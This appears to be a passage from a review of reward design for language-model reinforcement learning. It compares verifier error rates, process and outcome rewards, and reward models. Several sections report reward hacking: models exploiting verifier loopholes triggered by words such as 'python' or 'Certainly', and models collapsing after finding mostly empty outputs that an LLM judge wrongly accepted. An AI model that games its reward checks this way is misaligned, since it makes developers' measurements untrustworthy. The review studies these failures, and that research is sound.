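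The effect of reward errors also depends on the base model. In Lv's experiments, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the verdicts were reversed for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the verdicts were reversed for 30% of questions.

The direction of the errors may matter as well. A common summary of verifier quality is

> J = 1 − share of wrong answers accepted − share of correct answers rejected

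A perfect verifier has J = 1, and one that guesses has J = 0. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment by Rad that held J at 0.3 on programming tasks. The final score was 20.8 without verifier errors, 16.0 when the verifier mostly erred by rejecting correct programs, and 14.6 when it mostly erred by accepting wrong ones. Errors lowered the score by a fairly large amount, but the 1.4-point difference between the two kinds could easily be noise.

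### Errors that a model can learn to exploit

Random verifier errors give a model no consistent pattern to exploit. Results are very different when the verifier makes the same mistake every time and the model can trigger it. *Checking the Checkers* summarises work by Egashira and colleagues, who tested this on arithmetic problems by adding a specific loophole to a correct verifier. With a loophole for answers containing "python", pass@1 ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under the correct verifier. With a loophole for answers opening with "Certainly", pass@1 levelled off at 64.3%. The model did not exploit a loophole that worked only half the time.

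The damage depended on how much the trigger raised an answer's expected advantage and on how often the model produced the trigger before training. A phrase the model never writes can't earn a reward, so training can't reinforce it. The same faulty verifier may therefore severely damage one base model without harming another. An 85-point drop is many times larger than any variation between seeds seen in comparable training, so it doesn't need a statistical test.

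When exploitation depends on a chance discovery, the average score can be misleading. *Checking the Checkers* reports ten training runs on maths problems, with answers judged by a language model. In five of them, the trained model collapsed after finding outputs, most of them empty, that the judge wrongly accepted. At that rate, a team would have a one in two chance of missing the problem with a single run, and a one in eight chance with three.

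The researchers then fine-tuned the judge to reject the outputs that had fooled it. Over ten seeds, the mean number of wrongly accepted answers during training fell from 655 to 42, but the median fell only from 168 to 40, so a few bad runs evidently account for much of the drop in the mean. The fine-tuned judge prevented all eight collapses that had occurred on two datasets. This is good evidence that changing the reward reduced exploitation, although a new search still found outputs that the fine-tuned judge accepted in 9% to 31% of cases.

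### Process and outcome rewards

In an early study from 2022, Uesato and colleagues used GSM8K to compare feedback on reasoning steps with feedback on final answers. Models trained on final answers made about as many answer errors as models trained on steps, and they needed fewer human labels, but they more often reached a right answer through faulty reasoning. Getting reliable reasoning as well as correct answers required feedback on the steps, or a learned model that imitated such feedback.

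Training a language model only on a learned model's scores for its reasoning steps can reduce its accuracy. *Checking the Checkers* describes recent work by Agrawal in which these process scores were the whole reward for training a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The scores kept rising while the trained model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.1% to 31.2%. Using process scores only when every answer in a group was wrong avoided the problem. An outcome reward gives those groups no update, so process scores can add information there without ranking a wrong answer above a correct one.

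A 40-point fall is far beyond normal training noise, but it shows that one learned process reward model failed with one small language model, not that process rewards are weak in general. The reward model may have failed partly because such models respond to wording. In another experiment in the same review, 43% of the gain in process reward disappeared when researchers rephrased the answers.

The result of such a comparison can also depend on the algorithm. In Wang's household-task experiments, a small reward at each step ruined training when GRPO divided by the standard deviation, but not when it left out the division. Two teams comparing process and outcome rewards could therefore reach opposite conclusions if one used the division and the other didn't.

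### Reward models, word overlap and checklists

For open-ended requests, the choice is often between learned reward models. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, trained models to reason before answering everyday requests, with a reward model scoring only the final answer. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with each of three reward models, starting from the same initial fine-tuning. The reward models are also built on Llama-3.1-8B, so their size doesn't confound the comparison.

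| Test | Skywork-V1 | Skywork-V2 | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench (chat, −100 to 100) | 38.1 | 40.9 | −5.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 52.3 | 53.2 | 43.3 |
| ArenaHard V2 (chat) | 15.9 | 22.8 | 6.9 |
| Creative writing | 80.9 | 80.4 | 63.3 |
| PopQA (rare facts) | 30.3 | 33.7 | 32.6 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 15.6 | 19.7 | 16.7 |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 61.7 | 47.7 | 54.6 |
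| Average | 42.1 | 42.6 | 30.2 |

The paper gives one score per arm, so the variation between training runs is unknown. A cautious assumption is the largest estimate in the earlier studies, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. Two single runs with the same reward would then differ by up to 12 points in 95% of cases. On the three chat tests, models trained with ArmoRM scored an average of 20.6 points lower than those trained with Skywork-V1 when they reasoned before answering, and 23.3 points lower when they did not. A real difference between the rewards is by far the most likely explanation. On the same tests, the two Skywork versions differed by 3.6 points with reasoning and 1.0 without, which could be due to chance.

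The overall average exaggerates ArmoRM's deficit because WildBench, whose scale is twice as wide as the others, accounts for more than half of the gap. The average also obscures a difference between the two Skywork versions. The model trained with Skywork-V2 scored 14 points lower on general knowledge than the one trained with Skywork-V1, but their averages are nearly identical because it did better on other tests. Without reasoning, the difference in general knowledge was 5.6 points. Bhaskar and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a strong reward model can improve chat while maintaining other abilities.

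These three arms are variations on a single recipe, which suggests that they shared the same 7,500 training prompts and the same training length. The paper also compares the recipe with methods that use different kinds of reward, and those methods may not have shared the same prompts or training length. One uses BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences an answer shares with a reference answer. Another uses checklists that a judge works through. Bhaskar and colleagues report that their approach does substantially better than both.

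The main text doesn't establish that these methods used the same data or training length, and it notes that such methods typically don't train the model to reason at length before answering. That difference alone could matter, since adding reasoning with the same reward model raised the average chat score by 3.3 to 8.2 points in the paper's own experiments with Llama models and GRPO. The comparison therefore supports preferring the whole recipe, but not the claim that a learned reward model is a better reward than BLEU or a checklist. Testing that claim would require training the same model on the same prompts for the same time, with reasoning in every run, and changing only how each answer is scored.

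### What each study held equal

"Clear difference" in the last column means an effect well above the likely training noise.

| Comparison | Held equal | Also differed, or unclear | Runs per arm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small or full tests for code (Zheng and colleagues) | Starting checkpoint, problems, steps, settings | Which problems produced updates | 3 | Clear difference in types of failure; pass@1 equivalent within about 1 point for the larger model |
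| Length penalty or interruptions (Khatri and colleagues) | Starting checkpoint, problems, GPU-hours, other settings | The penalty arm also lost the interruptions | 1 and 3 | No difference detected |
| Four next-token rewards (Dong and colleagues) | Base model | Training length of the alternatives | Not given | Described as comparable, without scores |
| Correct verifier or 10% random errors (Hou) | Base model, prompt, steps, settings | Number of seeds | 1 and 2 | No difference detected; a large loss remains possible |
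| Correct verifier or format only (Hou) | Base model, prompt, steps, settings | Number of seeds | 1 and 2 | Clear difference |
| Correct verifier or one with a loophole (Egashira and colleagues) | Task, and the verifier apart from the loophole | Other settings unclear | Not given | Clear difference for loopholes that the model could exploit reliably |
| Original or improved judge (in *Checking the Checkers*) | Trained model and datasets | Other settings unclear | 10 | Clear difference in the number of collapses |
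| Process model as the whole reward or only for failed groups (Agrawal) | Not given in the review | Most settings unclear | Not given | Clear difference, for one small model |
| Three reward models (Bhaskar and colleagues) | Base model, initial fine-tuning, probably prompts and length | Tuning for each reward model | Apparently 1 | ArmoRM clearly worse at chat; no difference detected at chat between the Skywork versions |
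| Reward model, BLEU or checklist (Bhaskar and colleagues) | Not established | Reasoning before the answer, possibly data and length | Not given | Can't isolate the reward |
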